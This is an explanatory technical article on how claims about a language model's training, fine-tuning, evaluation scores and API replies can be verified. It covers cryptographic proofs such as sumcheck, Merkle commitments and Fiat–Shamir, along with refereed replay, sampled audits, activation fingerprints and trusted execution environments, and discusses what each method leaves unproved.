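# Proofs of Training, Fine-Tuning, Inference and Evaluation for Language Models: What Each Must Establish

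## What a proof about a model's computation is, and the four kinds of claim

A language model is a set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to continue a text. Its developer usually keeps both on machines that outsiders cannot observe. A proof about a model's computation is evidence that lets an outsider check a statement about how the weights were produced, what the model wrote, or how it scored on an evaluation. The evidence may be cryptographic, a record that someone else can check by redoing the computation, or a signed report from a secure chip. For all three, the statement must be exact before anyone can check it.

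A company might make four claims about its model. It says that it trained the model on data it has declared, and that it fine-tuned the model for a client by training it further on the client's own examples. It also says that the model scored 90% on a safety test, and that the same model now answers the client's questions through an API, the interface a customer's software uses to send text and get text back.

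### What an outsider can check without a proof

The statement about the API is the easiest to test from outside, but even there the evidence is weak, because the client receives only text and many different computations can produce the same text. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) points out that the client cannot tell which model produced the text, or whether the provider compressed the weights more than it advertised, cut the answer short, or made the random choices fairly. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) starts from the same difficulty.

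An auditor can collect many replies and look for statistical oddities. *API-TAIL* (2026), a test that needs only the returned text, kept its false-alarm rate at or below 6.9% on 26 honest services. When a provider swapped in another model for one request in ten, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. This is useful for policing a market, but it does not help a client who needs to know about one particular reply, because a partial substitution leaves no sign in any single response. Such tests also tend to need a genuine copy of the model for comparison. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) covers only models whose weights are public, and the company in the example has not published its weights.

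Anyone with the safety test's questions can rerun it through the API, but the provider may recognise the questions. The rank-based study warns that a dishonest provider could spot a test's unusual queries and route them to the genuine model, and *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) analyses this kind of benchmark evasion among other attacks. The client has less evidence about the fine-tuning job. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) note in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that a service may skip part of the data or use different settings from those it declared. In either case, the client still gets back a model that behaves somewhat differently from before.

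Researchers have tried to check training data with membership inference, which uses a model's response to a document to guess whether the document was in the training set. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that such a guess cannot serve as proof. Proof would need a low false-positive rate, and measuring that rate would take comparable models trained without the document, which nobody can efficiently produce for a large model with an unknown training set. The paper does accept evidence from planted "canary" text, watermarked data and passages extracted from the model. These methods show at most that certain data was used in training, and do not address the company's claim that it used the declared data and nothing else. Regulators also have to rely on the developer's own reports when they apply rules based on how much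 computing a training run used, according to Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

### Fixing the material in advance

The *prover* is the party that makes a claim and supports it, here the company. The *verifier* is the party that checks the claim, which may be the client, a regulator, or anyone who downloads the proof. An *auditor* is a verifier who may also choose the challenges and may have permission to see private material.

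Both sides need a way to refer to the same weights and data without the prover handing them over. They can use a *hash* function, which turns a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits long. Nobody knows how to find two files that produce the same string. Changing a single weight from 0.31 to 0.32 produces an entirely different string.

If the prover hashes a whole dataset at once, the verifier needs every document to check any one of them against the hash. A *Merkle tree* avoids this. The prover hashes each document separately, hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, the root. To show later that a certain document sits at a certain place, the prover reveals the document and the neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier recomputes the path up to the root. This requires three extra hashes for eight documents and twenty for a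 million.

A published root is one form of *commitment*, a short fingerprint that fixes data or weights so that the prover cannot change them unnoticed. Commitments allow a challenge that the prover could not prepare for. In *VeriLLM* (2025), a scheme for running models across machines that do not trust one another, each machine first posts the Merkle root of its intermediate results. After all the roots are public, the protocol hashes them together into a seed that determines which positions the machines must reveal. This order, called commit-then-challenge, means that a machine must post its root before it can know which positions will be checked, and it cannot replace false values afterwards.

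A plain hash hides content only if nobody can guess the content. The hash of "yes" is easy to recognise, so a commitment meant to keep a secret mixes in random bits. A commitment also shows nothing about the quality or origin of the bytes it fixes. The company could commit to a dataset with false licence labels, or to weights it copied from a competitor. The verifier also needs to get the fingerprint from a source it can trust. Solberg has a registry publish it with the model's release and rules out taking it from the server that answers the request. A client who accepted the fingerprint sent with the reply would learn only that some model had written the reply.

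### From a claim to a relation

Once the material is fixed, the claim must be stated exactly. Zcash's *Proof systems*, a guide for programmers, defines a *relation* as a specification of which combinations of public and private inputs are valid. The public inputs are the *instance*, the private inputs are the *witness*, and the *public statement* is the claim that some witness forms a valid combination with the instance. The vocabulary comes from ZKProof (2018), a community effort to standardise the field.

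In a small example from arithmetic, the public statement is "8,633 is a product of two whole numbers greater than 1", and the private witness is the pair 89 and 97. The relation pairs each number with any two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to it. If the relation left out the condition "greater than 1", a prover could use the witness 1 and 8,641 to pass off the prime number 8,641 as composite, even if the proof system worked perfectly.

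Claims about models have the same form. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual version for a model's answer. The prover publishes a commitment to the weights θ, a commitment to the input x, and the output y, and proves that it can open both commitments to values for which y = f_θ(x). Omitting a condition weakens the claim here too. Solberg includes the stopping rule in the relation because otherwise every beginning of a valid reply would also count as valid, and a server could cut its answers short and still prove them correct.

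A proof system for a relation should have three properties.

*Completeness* means that an honest prover succeeds. Someone who has the factors 89 and 97 can always produce a proof that the verifier accepts.

*Soundness* means that a false claim passes only with a small, stated probability, which is never quite zero. Thaler's monograph *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, a standard reference, also distinguishes interactive proofs from "arguments", for which convincing proofs of false statements may exist but finding one would take an enormous amount of computing power. Most practical systems are arguments, so their stated error has to be read with the cheat's computing power in mind. Solberg reports an error of 2⁻¹⁰³ for the interactive form of the protocol. In the non-interactive form, a cheat builds the proof alone and can keep trying. The bound grows with the number of attempts, and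 after 2⁶⁰ hash computations it is about 2⁻⁴³, or one in nine trillion.

*Zero knowledge* means that the verifier learns nothing about the witness except that the claim is true. This has little use for 8,633, which anyone can factor, but for a number of six hundred digits the verifier would learn that factors exist without getting any help finding them. A proof need not be zero knowledge. Each of Solberg's proofs, for example, exposes a few of the encoded weights, so about 19,000 of them would be enough to reconstruct the whole model.

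Countless files share any given 256-bit hash, even though nobody can find two of them. The statement "there exists a dataset with this hash that yields these weights" might therefore be true only because of some meaningless file that no one has ever seen. The verifier needs *knowledge soundness*, a stronger requirement under which a prover who passes must hold a valid witness. *ZKBoost* (2026), which proves the training of a common kind of decision-tree model, requires whoever produces a valid proof to "know" a dataset and a model derived from it by the declared algorithm.

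### One training step and one reply

The relations for language models are built from two computations. Both work on *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a model divides text into.

In a forward pass, the model turns the tokens it has so far into lists of numbers and sends these through a stack of layers that multiply them by the weights. The result is one score for every token in the model's vocabulary, which has about 152,000 tokens in the Qwen2.5-32B model that Solberg uses. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose it gives "safe" 0.6, "fine" 0.3 and "bad" 0.1. With greedy decoding, the model always takes "safe". With sampling, the server draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks "safe" if the number is at most 0.6, "fine" if it is above 0.6 but at most 0.9, and "bad" if it is higher. A draw of 0.72 gives "fine". The server appends the chosen token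 and repeats the process until it reaches a stop token or a length limit.

Whoever controls the draws can influence the reply. Solberg's scheme derives the draws from a seed, a hash of the weight commitment, the prompt, the decoding rules and a fresh random number (a nonce) that the client supplies. Computing a test score requires the same forward passes over a set of questions, followed by a marking rule.

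A training step begins with a forward pass over text whose continuation is already known. The loss measures how badly the model predicted it: if the model gave the true next token a probability of 0.25, that token contributes −log 0.25, about 1.39. A backward pass then works out the gradient, meaning how the loss would change with each weight, and the optimiser moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, write the simplest version as

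Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η · ∇L,

where η is the learning rate. A weight of 0.500 with a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01 becomes 0.480. The next step takes another batch of data and starts from there.

Language models are trained with a more elaborate rule, which *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) writes as θₜ₊₁ = Opt(θₜ, ∇L, ηₜ, sₜ). The extra term sₜ holds values the optimiser keeps between steps, such as running averages of earlier gradients. Continuing a run exactly requires these values as well as the weights, along with the position in the data, the learning-rate schedule and the state of the random-number generator. Together these make up the *training state*. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model saved during or after the run. The *trace* is the record of intermediate values from training or from generating a reply. Fine-tuning repeats the same step on different data, often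 computing the loss on the answer but not the question.

### The four claims

The table shows what a proof of each of the company's four statements must establish, and what a reader might wrongly think it covers.

| The question answered | The inputs bound | The output bound | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training:** did the declared run produce these weights? | Starting weights, dataset and its order, code, optimiser settings, random seeds | A commitment to the final weights | That the data were lawful or accurately described; that the model is good or safe; that no other run took place |
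| **Fine-tuning:** did this job turn the base model into the client's version? | A commitment to the base model, the client's dataset, the fine-tuning program and its settings | A commitment to the changed or added weights | How the base model came about; whether the client's data improved it |
| **Evaluation:** did this model get this score? | A commitment to the weights, the test questions, the prompt format, the marking rule | The score | That the test measures safety; that the model had never seen the questions, unless the auditor chose fresh ones after the commitment |
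| **Inference:** did this model write this reply? | A commitment to the weights, the full prompt with any hidden instructions, the sampling rule and seed, the stopping rule | The exact sequence of tokens | That the reply is true; how the weights came about; anything about other replies |

Only the weight commitment connects one row with another. If the score and the replies are tied to different commitments, the company has proved true claims about two different models.

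### Procedure and outcome

A *procedure proof* shows that a declared procedure produced the weights. An *outcome proof* shows that committed weights have some property, however they were produced. Neither implies the other. If the company had copied its model from a competitor, it could still prove the 90% score, because the score depends only on the weights. It could also give a valid procedure proof for a dangerous model if it had trained the model exactly as declared on a dataset that someone had secretly poisoned.

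Proving a procedure takes more computation than proving an outcome, which gives developers a reason to prove outcomes. A procedure proof has to account for the forward pass, backward pass and optimiser update of every step, so the work grows with the length of the run. Liang and colleagues report that Kaizen, a system that proves gradient descent in full, needs about 15 minutes of proving for each training iteration of a small image network. Their own relation contains one evaluation of the finished checkpoint, v = L(f(S)), where S is a set of texts that the auditor picks after the trainer has committed. The work needed to prove it does not depend on the number of training steps.

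Some proofs combine these kinds of claim. Allen and colleagues describe ZkAudit, which works in two stages. First, the provider commits to the dataset and the weights and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights, which is a procedure proof. Later, an auditor can request the result of any agreed function of the dataset or the weights, with a proof that the result is correct. This second stage can yield an outcome proof about the weights or a fact about the data.

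### A valid trace and an actual event

A relation refers to a date, a place or a person only if whoever writes it includes one. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) explains that cryptographic protocols of its kind prove the *existence* of a legitimate gradient-based path from a public starting model to the released one. Such a path exists whether the company computed it last week in its own data centre or a contractor computed it a year ago abroad. For many purposes the difference is unimportant, for example to a client who wants to know that the fine-tuning used the right data.

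It matters a good deal to an inspector who must establish what a particular data centre was doing in a given month. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues observe that without an independent witness, every commitment comes from the trainer, who could fabricate a consistent set for "phantom computations". They propose placing a device on the network cables between the machines to hash the traffic as it passes.

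Cryptography can at least narrow down when a computation took place. If the company posts a commitment to its weights on a public ledger on 1 March, the weights existed by that date. If a client sends a fresh nonce on 2 March and the random draws depend on it, the server cannot have made those draws before then. Greedy decoding makes no random draws, so the nonce does not set this limit. Solberg notes that a server may then store the proof for a repeated prompt and send it again, and calls this harmless. It is harmless for a client who wants a correct reply, but somebody using proofs to measure how much computing took place would count the same work twice.

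Proving who did the work is harder still. Jia and colleagues wanted their method to settle ownership disputes over stolen models, so they required evidence that the prover had put in the computing effort and that the training steps were correct. They assume the thief has the weights and the dataset but not the random choices made during training, and they argue that working backwards from the final weights to a plausible history takes at least as much effort as training. But if the training record leaks along with the weights, the thief can present the same evidence as the owner.

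### Where the labels come from

The oldest source of these proofs is work on delegated computation. Interactive proofs date from the 1980s, and Thaler describes their purpose as letting an untrusted prover guarantee that it performed a requested computation correctly. Researchers applied such proofs to neural networks much later. *VeriLoRA* (2025) traces verifiable inference back to SafetyNets, which used interactive proofs to check a network's predictions without hiding anything, and credits ZKML with the first complete zero-knowledge proof of inference for GPT-2, a small early language model. zkLLM then reached 13 billion parameters. By November 2026, Solberg's prover covered all 64 layers of a 32-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor, though without zero knowledge. Products have been slower to appear. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it studied offered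 zero-knowledge proofs of inference.

Proof-of-learning, introduced by Jia and colleagues in 2021, took a different approach. It drew on proof-of-work, the family of puzzles behind Bitcoin, and on the simplest way to verify a computation, which is to repeat it. The trainer keeps a log of checkpoints and data batches, and the verifier recomputes a selection of the steps. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) states the condition that each logged set of weights must lie within a distance ε of the weights the update rule produces from the previous set. The tolerance ε is needed because the same step can give slightly different numbers on different hardware. In 2023, Garg and colleagues combined the two approaches in zero-knowledge proofs of training, at first for logistic regression, a far simpler model than a neural network.

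The names have not settled because the field has several origins. Xia and colleagues, reviewing it in November 2026, sort proofs into three classes by what they certify: inference, training together with fine-tuning, and "training audit and privacy proofs". *VeriLoRA* also uses three classes: inference, training and testing. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) builds on a survey that classifies proofs by stage of the engineering workflow, from data preparation to monitoring a model in use. Xia and colleagues' audit class includes claims about both procedure and outcome. It contains proofs that every training step added the noise a privacy guarantee requires, which concern the procedure, and zkLLMPoT, which concerns only the outcome.

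The phrase "proof of training" has two meanings. Garg and colleagues use it for a proof that a declared algorithm, run on a committed dataset, produced the model. Liang and colleagues use it in the name of a system whose relation leaves out the training data, the backward pass and the optimiser, and they state the contrast with Garg openly. In the "training data proof" of Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, the prover is an author or publisher trying to show that a developer used their work. A client who is offered a proof of training should ask for the relation and check it for a commitment to the dataset. Without one, the proof cannot support the company's first statement, that it trained the model on the data it declared.

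## Choosing how the claim will be checked

Once the relation is exact, the verifier needs a way to check whether it holds. The company could attach a cryptographic proof to its claim, pay a second firm to repeat the work, open part of its records for replay, publish measurements of the model's internal values, or run the model inside a secure chip. These methods differ in what the verifier must take on trust, who gets to see the weights, and how much computation they require, which ranges from almost none to thousands of times the original. All of them depend on how the computer rounds, so the relation has to specify that first.

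### Rounding and the order of addition

Models usually compute with floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a fixed number of significant digits. In the common 32-bit format, representable numbers near 100 million are 8 apart. Suppose a computer has to add 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1. If it starts with the first two, it gets 0, and the total is 1. If it starts with the last two, it gets −99,999,999, rounds this to −100,000,000, and ends with a total of 0.

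A graphics processor splits a long sum among many threads. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) explains that the order of the additions then depends on factors such as the number of cores and the amount of memory, and that a different layout of the numbers in memory can change the order even on one device. Two honest providers can therefore run the same model on the same prompt and get different bits. The differences start out tiny, but Solberg points out that one changed token alters every token after it.

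So y = f_θ(x) does not determine a single y until the relation specifies the arithmetic. One option is to require exact agreement. A provider can achieve this by running the model in integer arithmetic, where the order of addition doesn't change the sum, or by making every machine add in the same order, as Arun and colleagues do with their RepOps library. The verifier then compares hashes, and the check fails if even one bit differs.

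The other option is a tolerance, where the verifier accepts any result within a small distance of its own. The provider can keep its usual software, but the tolerance must be wide enough to cover the variation that hardware causes in honest results, and a dishonest provider can exploit that margin. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) requires bit-identical results because a provider could stay within the tolerance at every check while its deviations added up to a different model. Replay can use either exact matching or a tolerance, but the cryptographic proofs described next need exact arithmetic.

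### A matrix product checked by hand

Most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication, and the usual way to prove a matrix product is *sumcheck*, a protocol that Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan devised. It works modulo a prime p, which means that both parties keep only the remainder after dividing by p. Take p = 101 and these matrices, with a semicolon between rows:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50].

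The prover claims that AB = C. Both parties turn each matrix into a polynomial, its *multilinear extension*, which gives the entries of the matrix when its variables are 0 or 1:

Ã(x, k) = 1 + 2x + k
B̃(k, y) = 5 + 2k + y
C̃(x, y) = 19 + 24x + 3y + 4xy

For example, Ã(1, 0) = 3 is the entry in the second row and first column of A. The polynomials also have values at points that correspond to no entry, such as x = 2, and the protocol depends on these. If AB = C, then for every x and y

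C̃(x, y) = Ã(x, 0)·B̃(0, y) + Ã(x, 1)·B̃(1, y).

The check then runs as follows.

1. The verifier picks a random point, say (2, 3), and computes C̃(2, 3) = 100. The prover now has to show that the two products add up to 100.
2. The prover sends the polynomial g(k) = Ã(2, k)·B̃(k, 3) = (5 + k)(8 + 2k) = 40 + 18k + 2k².
3. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 10, and computes g(10) = 420, which leaves the remainder 16.
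5. The verifier works out Ã(2, 10) = 15 and B̃(10, 3) = 28. Their product is also 420, so it accepts.

Suppose the prover has changed the 50 in C to 51. This adds a term xy to C̃, so its value at (2, 3) becomes 106, or 5 modulo 101. The values of the true polynomial g at 0 and 1 add up to 100, so sending g would fail the check at step 3. The prover has to send a different polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 106, perhaps 43 + 18k + 2k². At k = 10 this gives 423, or 19 modulo 101, but the real matrices give 16, so the verifier rejects.

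A more carefully chosen false polynomial would not help the prover much, because two different quadratics agree on at most two of the 101 possible challenges. The prover could also get lucky at step 1, since the wrong entry has no effect if the verifier picks x = 0 or y = 0. Together the two chances come to about 4%. Real systems make them negligible by drawing challenges from a far larger set, which has about 2¹²⁴ elements in Solberg.

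In a larger product, k might take 1,024 values. It then has ten binary digits, and the protocol takes one round for each digit. In round i, the prover sums over the later digits and sends the result as a polynomial gᵢ in the i-th digit. *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) writes the verifier's check as gᵢ(0) + gᵢ(1) = gᵢ₋₁(rᵢ₋₁), where rᵢ₋₁ is the random number from the previous round. A prover who starts from a false sum has to send a false polynomial, and the verifier misses it only if some random number is a point where the false polynomial and the true one have the same value. The probability of this is at most n·d/|F| for n rounds, polynomials of degree d and random numbers drawn from a set of size |F|. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) contains a computer-checked proof of this bound.

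The version for matrices comes from Thaler's *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (2013). Georgetown University's *Lecture 5* gives timings for two 2,048 × 2,048 matrices. Multiplying them by the textbook method took 18.23 seconds. The prover needed another 0.13 seconds for the proof, the verifier took 0.30 seconds to check it, and the two exchanged 288 bytes.

The same lecture compares sumcheck with a simpler test that Freivalds published in 1979. In Freivalds' test, the verifier picks a random vector v and checks that A(Bv) equals Cv, and the prover does no extra work. But the verifier must have all of C, and inside a language model C is one of many intermediate tables that the verifier never receives. Sumcheck needs only one value of C̃, and it turns a claim about that value into claims about one value of Ã and one of B̃. Since A is the output of the previous layer,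 the next sumcheck can start from the claim about Ã. This chaining is called the GKR protocol, and Solberg uses it to work backwards from the reply to the prompt.

### Lookup arguments for the non-linear steps

Exponentials, rounding and activation functions are awkward to write as sums of products, so the prover and verifier instead agree on a table of all valid input-output pairs. The prover then shows that every pair it used is in the table. To do this, it first combines each pair into a single number, input + β·output, using a random β from the verifier.

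Suppose the packed table holds 1, 4, 9 and 16, and the prover used 4, 4 and 9. The prover commits to these values and to how often each table entry occurs. The verifier then picks a random Z, and the prover shows that

1/(Z − 4) + 1/(Z − 4) + 1/(Z − 9) = 2/(Z − 4) + 1/(Z − 9).

The left side has one term for each value used, and the right side has one term for each table entry, multiplied by that entry's count. If the prover had used a 5, the left side would contain 1/(Z − 5), and no counts on the right could make the two sides agree at more than a few values of Z. The prover had to fix the counts before it knew Z. *VeriLoRA* applies this identity to gradients as well as to the forward pass.

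At the scale of a language model, the identity can fail to detect false values. A false value a that occurs exactly p times contributes p/(Z − a), which is 0 modulo p, so the test misses it. Solberg's prime p is about 2.1 billion, and a sequence of 16,384 tokens needs about 700 billion lookups. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into chunks of at most 2³⁰, about 1.07 billion, and gives each chunk its own counts, so no value can occur p times within a chunk.

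Tables also grow quickly with input size. A table for a function of a 24-bit input needs 16.8 million rows. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes splitting the input into pieces of 5 to 12 bits to avoid this. Splitting works well for the exponential because eᵃ⁺ᵇ = eᵃ·eᵇ, so two tables of 4,096 rows and a multiplication can replace the large table.

### Opening the commitment

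At the end of the worked example, the verifier computed B̃(10, 3) = 28 from B. In a real proof, B is a weight matrix, which is large and may be secret, so the prover has to show that the matrix it committed to gives the value 28. Cryptographers call this *opening* the commitment at the point (10, 3).

In the method Solberg uses, the prover treats the entries of B as the coefficients of a polynomial, here f(X) = 5 + 7X + 6X² + 8X³. It evaluates f at twice as many points as coefficients, here eight, and puts the results in a Merkle tree, whose root is the commitment.

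The prover then *folds* the coefficients in pairs. The first fold uses the weights 1 − 10 and 10, turning 5 and 7 into 25, and 6 and 8 into 26. The second uses 1 − 3 and 3, turning 25 and 26 into 28. To check the first fold, the verifier opens the tree at two opposite points, for example f(1) = 26 and f(−1) = −4. Half their sum is 11 and half their difference is 15, and 11 + 10·(15 − 11) = 51. This matches the value of the folded polynomial, 25 + 26X², at X = 1. A real system folds with fresh random numbers and runs another sumcheck to connect the result to the point in question.

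Evaluating f at extra points makes a substitution easy to spot. Two different polynomials with four coefficients agree on at most three of the eight points, so a prover who switches to another matrix will be wrong on at least five. A modest number of random checks is therefore enough, even for a very large matrix. Solberg's verifier opens each column of weights at 153 random places, and these openings gradually leak the weights.

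Other systems build their commitments from elliptic curves and avoid large Merkle trees. Xia and colleagues proved the same model layer with a hash-based commitment and with an elliptic-curve one. The hash-based proof was about seven times as large, at 6.56 MB, but took about 60% less time to verify and about a third less time to generate. The two versions also used different primes, so the choice of commitment accounts for only part of these differences.

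Sumcheck needs a commitment for another reason. On its own, sumcheck doesn't hide the witness or give a proof much shorter than the witness, but researchers achieved both by adding cryptographic commitments (ZKProof, 2020).

### From a conversation to a file

In the protocols so far, the verifier answers each message with a random number. In the *Fiat–Shamir transformation*, the prover replaces each of these numbers with a hash of everything it has sent so far. This produces a file that anyone can check at any time. The prover cannot simply choose a convenient number, because changing an earlier message changes the hash unpredictably. But it can keep changing its messages and hashing them again until it gets a number that lets it cheat. With the 4% chance in the worked example, this would take about 25 attempts on average.

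A common mistake is to hash only part of the conversation. If the hash leaves out a message, a dishonest prover can see the challenge and then choose that message to fit it. *SoK* (2024), a survey of weaknesses in SNARKs (short non-interactive proofs), describes these "Frozen Heart" attacks. Hashing the whole transcript and the public statement prevents them. *Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Orrù, 2026), a draft specification, sets out how to encode each message before hashing it and how to turn the hash into a challenge, so programmers need not invent these details.

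The security proofs treat the hash as a perfectly random function. For the hash functions used in practice, security is only assumed to carry over, as Arnon and Yogev (2025) note in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) recounts a result showing that this assumption can fail. For every choice of hash function, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov construct a computation for which a GKR-based proof of a false statement passes.

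The attacker has to design the computation around the hash function, and an ordinary language model isn't designed that way. Cryptography Engineering's *How to prove false statements? (Part 1)* calls the attack real but "wildly contrived". The verifier can reduce the risk further by not letting the prover define the program. In Solberg's scheme, the registry that publishes the weight commitment also publishes a fingerprint of every table and constant.

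Ordinary bugs are probably the greater danger. The computer-checked core of *Soundness of the GKR Protocol* covers the interactive version but not Fiat–Shamir. Xia and colleagues found a more basic fault in a reworked release of zkLLM. The code did not tie the weights' values to the claim, so a proof still passed after someone changed the weights. A verifier can look for such faults by giving the software proofs with altered weights, prompts and outputs, and checking that it rejects each one.

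The other obstacle is the time and money that proving takes. On one graphics processor, Solberg's prover takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and proving a request of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. The overhead is far higher for training. Xia and colleagues took 38 to 253 seconds to prove a single fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, which is 5,000 to 11,100 times as long as the step itself. In early 2025 Arun and colleagues put the overhead of cryptographic proofs at 10,000 times or more, which is still about right for training but out of date for inference.

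Little of this overhead comes from the matrix sumcheck, which in Thaler's version took a fraction of the time needed for the multiplication itself. The prover also has to recompute the model modulo a prime and then commit to every intermediate value. In one of Xia and colleagues' zkLLM runs, the recomputation took 44% of the proving time.

### Two providers and a referee

Doing the work twice takes much less computation. In *refereed delegation*, which Canetti, Riva and Rothblum developed for ordinary programs, a client gives the same job to two or more providers. If they return the same result, the client accepts it. If they disagree, a referee with little computing power finds out who is wrong. This works because if two providers start from the same state and end in different ones, there is a first operation where their results differ.

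Arun and colleagues adapted this to neural networks. Their system, Verde, first looks for the training step where the providers diverge. The providers save checkpoints at intervals and narrow the range of possible steps in rounds. They don't hash the full training state after every step and send the list to the referee, because hashing the weights and optimiser values of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 15 seconds.

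Suppose the run has 8,000 steps and each provider keeps 20 checkpoints, one every 400 steps. The referee compares the providers' checkpoint hashes and finds the first checkpoint where they differ. Both providers rerun the 400 steps leading up to it, recording a hash every 20 steps. The referee again finds the first difference, and the providers rerun the 20 steps before it, recording a hash at every step. Each provider has then repeated 420 steps, about 5% of the run. With 100 checkpoints, the share falls to about 1%, but storing the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model takes a few terabytes instead of a few hundred gigabytes.

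To repeat the disputed step, the referee would have to download the whole training state and have a machine large enough to use it. Verde instead breaks the step into its individual operations, including those of the backward pass and the optimiser. For each operation, a provider records what it was, where its inputs came from, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The checkpoint hash is the Merkle root of these records, so a provider cannot change its records once the dispute reaches that step. The referee finds the first record on which the two sides differ and decides the dispute based on how the records differ.

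- If the records give different operations or connections, the referee compares them with the model that the client specified.
- If the input hashes differ, the referee traces the input to the starting checkpoint or to an earlier operation on which both providers agreed. Only one hash can match.
- If the inputs agree and the outputs differ, the referee obtains the inputs and carries out that single operation.

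This takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model. The paper estimates that the total computation, including the duplicated work, will stay below ten times that of the original job.

The honest provider wins every dispute, however many dishonest ones it faces. If all the providers are dishonest, the client gets a wrong result, and if they all return the same wrong result, no dispute arises. The client therefore needs providers who are unlikely to collude or to fail together, as they might if they rented the same data centre. Every machine must also produce identical bits, or the referee could rule against an honest provider because of a rounding difference. Finally, each provider must have the model and the data, so the company in the example would have to give its unpublished weights to another firm.

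### Replaying a random sample

An auditor with access to the company's records can manage with one provider by repeating only part of the run. The company saves a record of each step as it trains, and the auditor picks s of the N steps at random, recomputes them and compares. If k of the steps are bad, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s things out of n. The fraction is the share of samples that miss every bad step. For a run of 200 steps and a sample of 10, Xia and colleagues give these probabilities in their ReplayAudit paper:

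| Bad steps | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22.8% |
| 10 | 40.9% |

To have a 90% chance of finding at least one bad step, the auditor must check 74 steps if five are bad and 180 if only one is. In a run of a million steps, ten checks would have a 0.001% chance of finding a single bad one. Sampling is therefore a good way to catch a provider that skips much of the work to save money, but it is likely to miss one deliberate change.

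The value of k is easy to overestimate. If the company tampers with the weights at step 51 and then trains correctly from the altered weights, every later step is valid and k is 1. Replaying from checkpoints helps somewhat. With a checkpoint every five steps, an auditor who selects step 53 must start from step 50 and also recompute steps 51 and 52. Selecting any step from 51 to 55 therefore exposes a bad step 51, which raises the chance of detection from 5.0% to 22.8%. Replaying doesn't make a bad step 55 easier to detect, because the auditor recomputes it only if they select it. A cheat who knows the checkpoint interval will prefer to tamper with the last step before a checkpoint.

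The formula holds only if the company commits to all 200 steps before it learns which ten will be checked. Otherwise, it could compute those ten honestly and invent the other 190.

The company must also be unable to redraw the sample until it passes. Suppose it fakes half of the 200 steps. A random sample of ten would miss all the fakes only about once in 1,300 draws, so a single audit would almost certainly catch it. But if a hash of the company's own commitment chose the sample, the company could change an irrelevant byte, recompute the hash, and repeat until the sample contained no fakes. It would probably succeed within a few thousand tries, which take almost no time. Unlike a sampled audit, a cryptographic proof withstands this kind of search because its chance of error is so small.

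The ReplayAudit protocol therefore takes its randomness from a public beacon, a service that publishes fresh random numbers at fixed times. After the auditor acknowledges the company's commitment, the next beacon value determines the sample. This protection fails if the company can submit several commitments or choose among several beacon values. The auditor must also see the full training state and the batch of data to recompute a step.

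### Statistical fingerprints

A provider can record some of the values the model computes while generating a reply and send a compressed version of them with the text. TOPLOC, which Solberg describes among the alternatives to proof, does this with features of the floating-point activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. A verifier who has the model runs it on the same text and compares the resulting values with the compressed version. The compressed values contain far more information than the text alone, which is all that tests like *API-TAIL* can use.

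The comparison needs a threshold because machines round differently even when nobody cheats. Suppose that a change of hardware shifts an activation by up to 0.01, and that a compressed copy of the model shifts it by about 0.05. A threshold of 0.03 separates the two. If a milder compression shifts the activation by only 0.008, no threshold on that activation can separate it from hardware noise, and the verifier must combine many activations or many replies. The error rates come from experiments with particular models, machines and ways of cheating, so they are weak evidence about methods that nobody has tried. Xia and colleagues therefore class fingerprints as low-overhead, with statistical rather than cryptographic guarantees.

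### Trusted hardware

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a protected part of a processor that can produce a signed report, or *attestation*, of the code it has loaded. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes one way to do this. A small security component, the trusted platform module, measures each stage of the server's startup and reports a hash of the result. The hash shows that the server is running the approved code, that it is isolated from other programs, and that nobody can inspect its memory with debugging tools. A separate key server checks the report against the expected values before releasing the keys that decrypt the weights and the users' prompts.

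Anthropic's design is meant to keep data secret. Proving a claim about a reply would take more, because the hash identifies the program that started but does not cover what it later computed. The approved program would have to hash the weights it loads, then sign that hash together with the prompt, settings and reply, using a private key that never leaves the protected environment. The attestation would also have to include the matching public key. Otherwise a provider could present a genuine attestation from one machine with a reply from another.

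The verifier then has to trust several parties that it would not have to trust with a cryptographic proof. The chip's maker has to keep its signing keys safe and its design free of flaws. Someone must have reviewed the approved code, because an attestation is valid even if the program has a bug. The key server determines what counts as trusted. Anthropic says the technology for sharing encrypted memory with an AI accelerator is not yet well established, so for now it also relies on its computing suppliers for the data centre's physical security and for the software that separates virtual machines.

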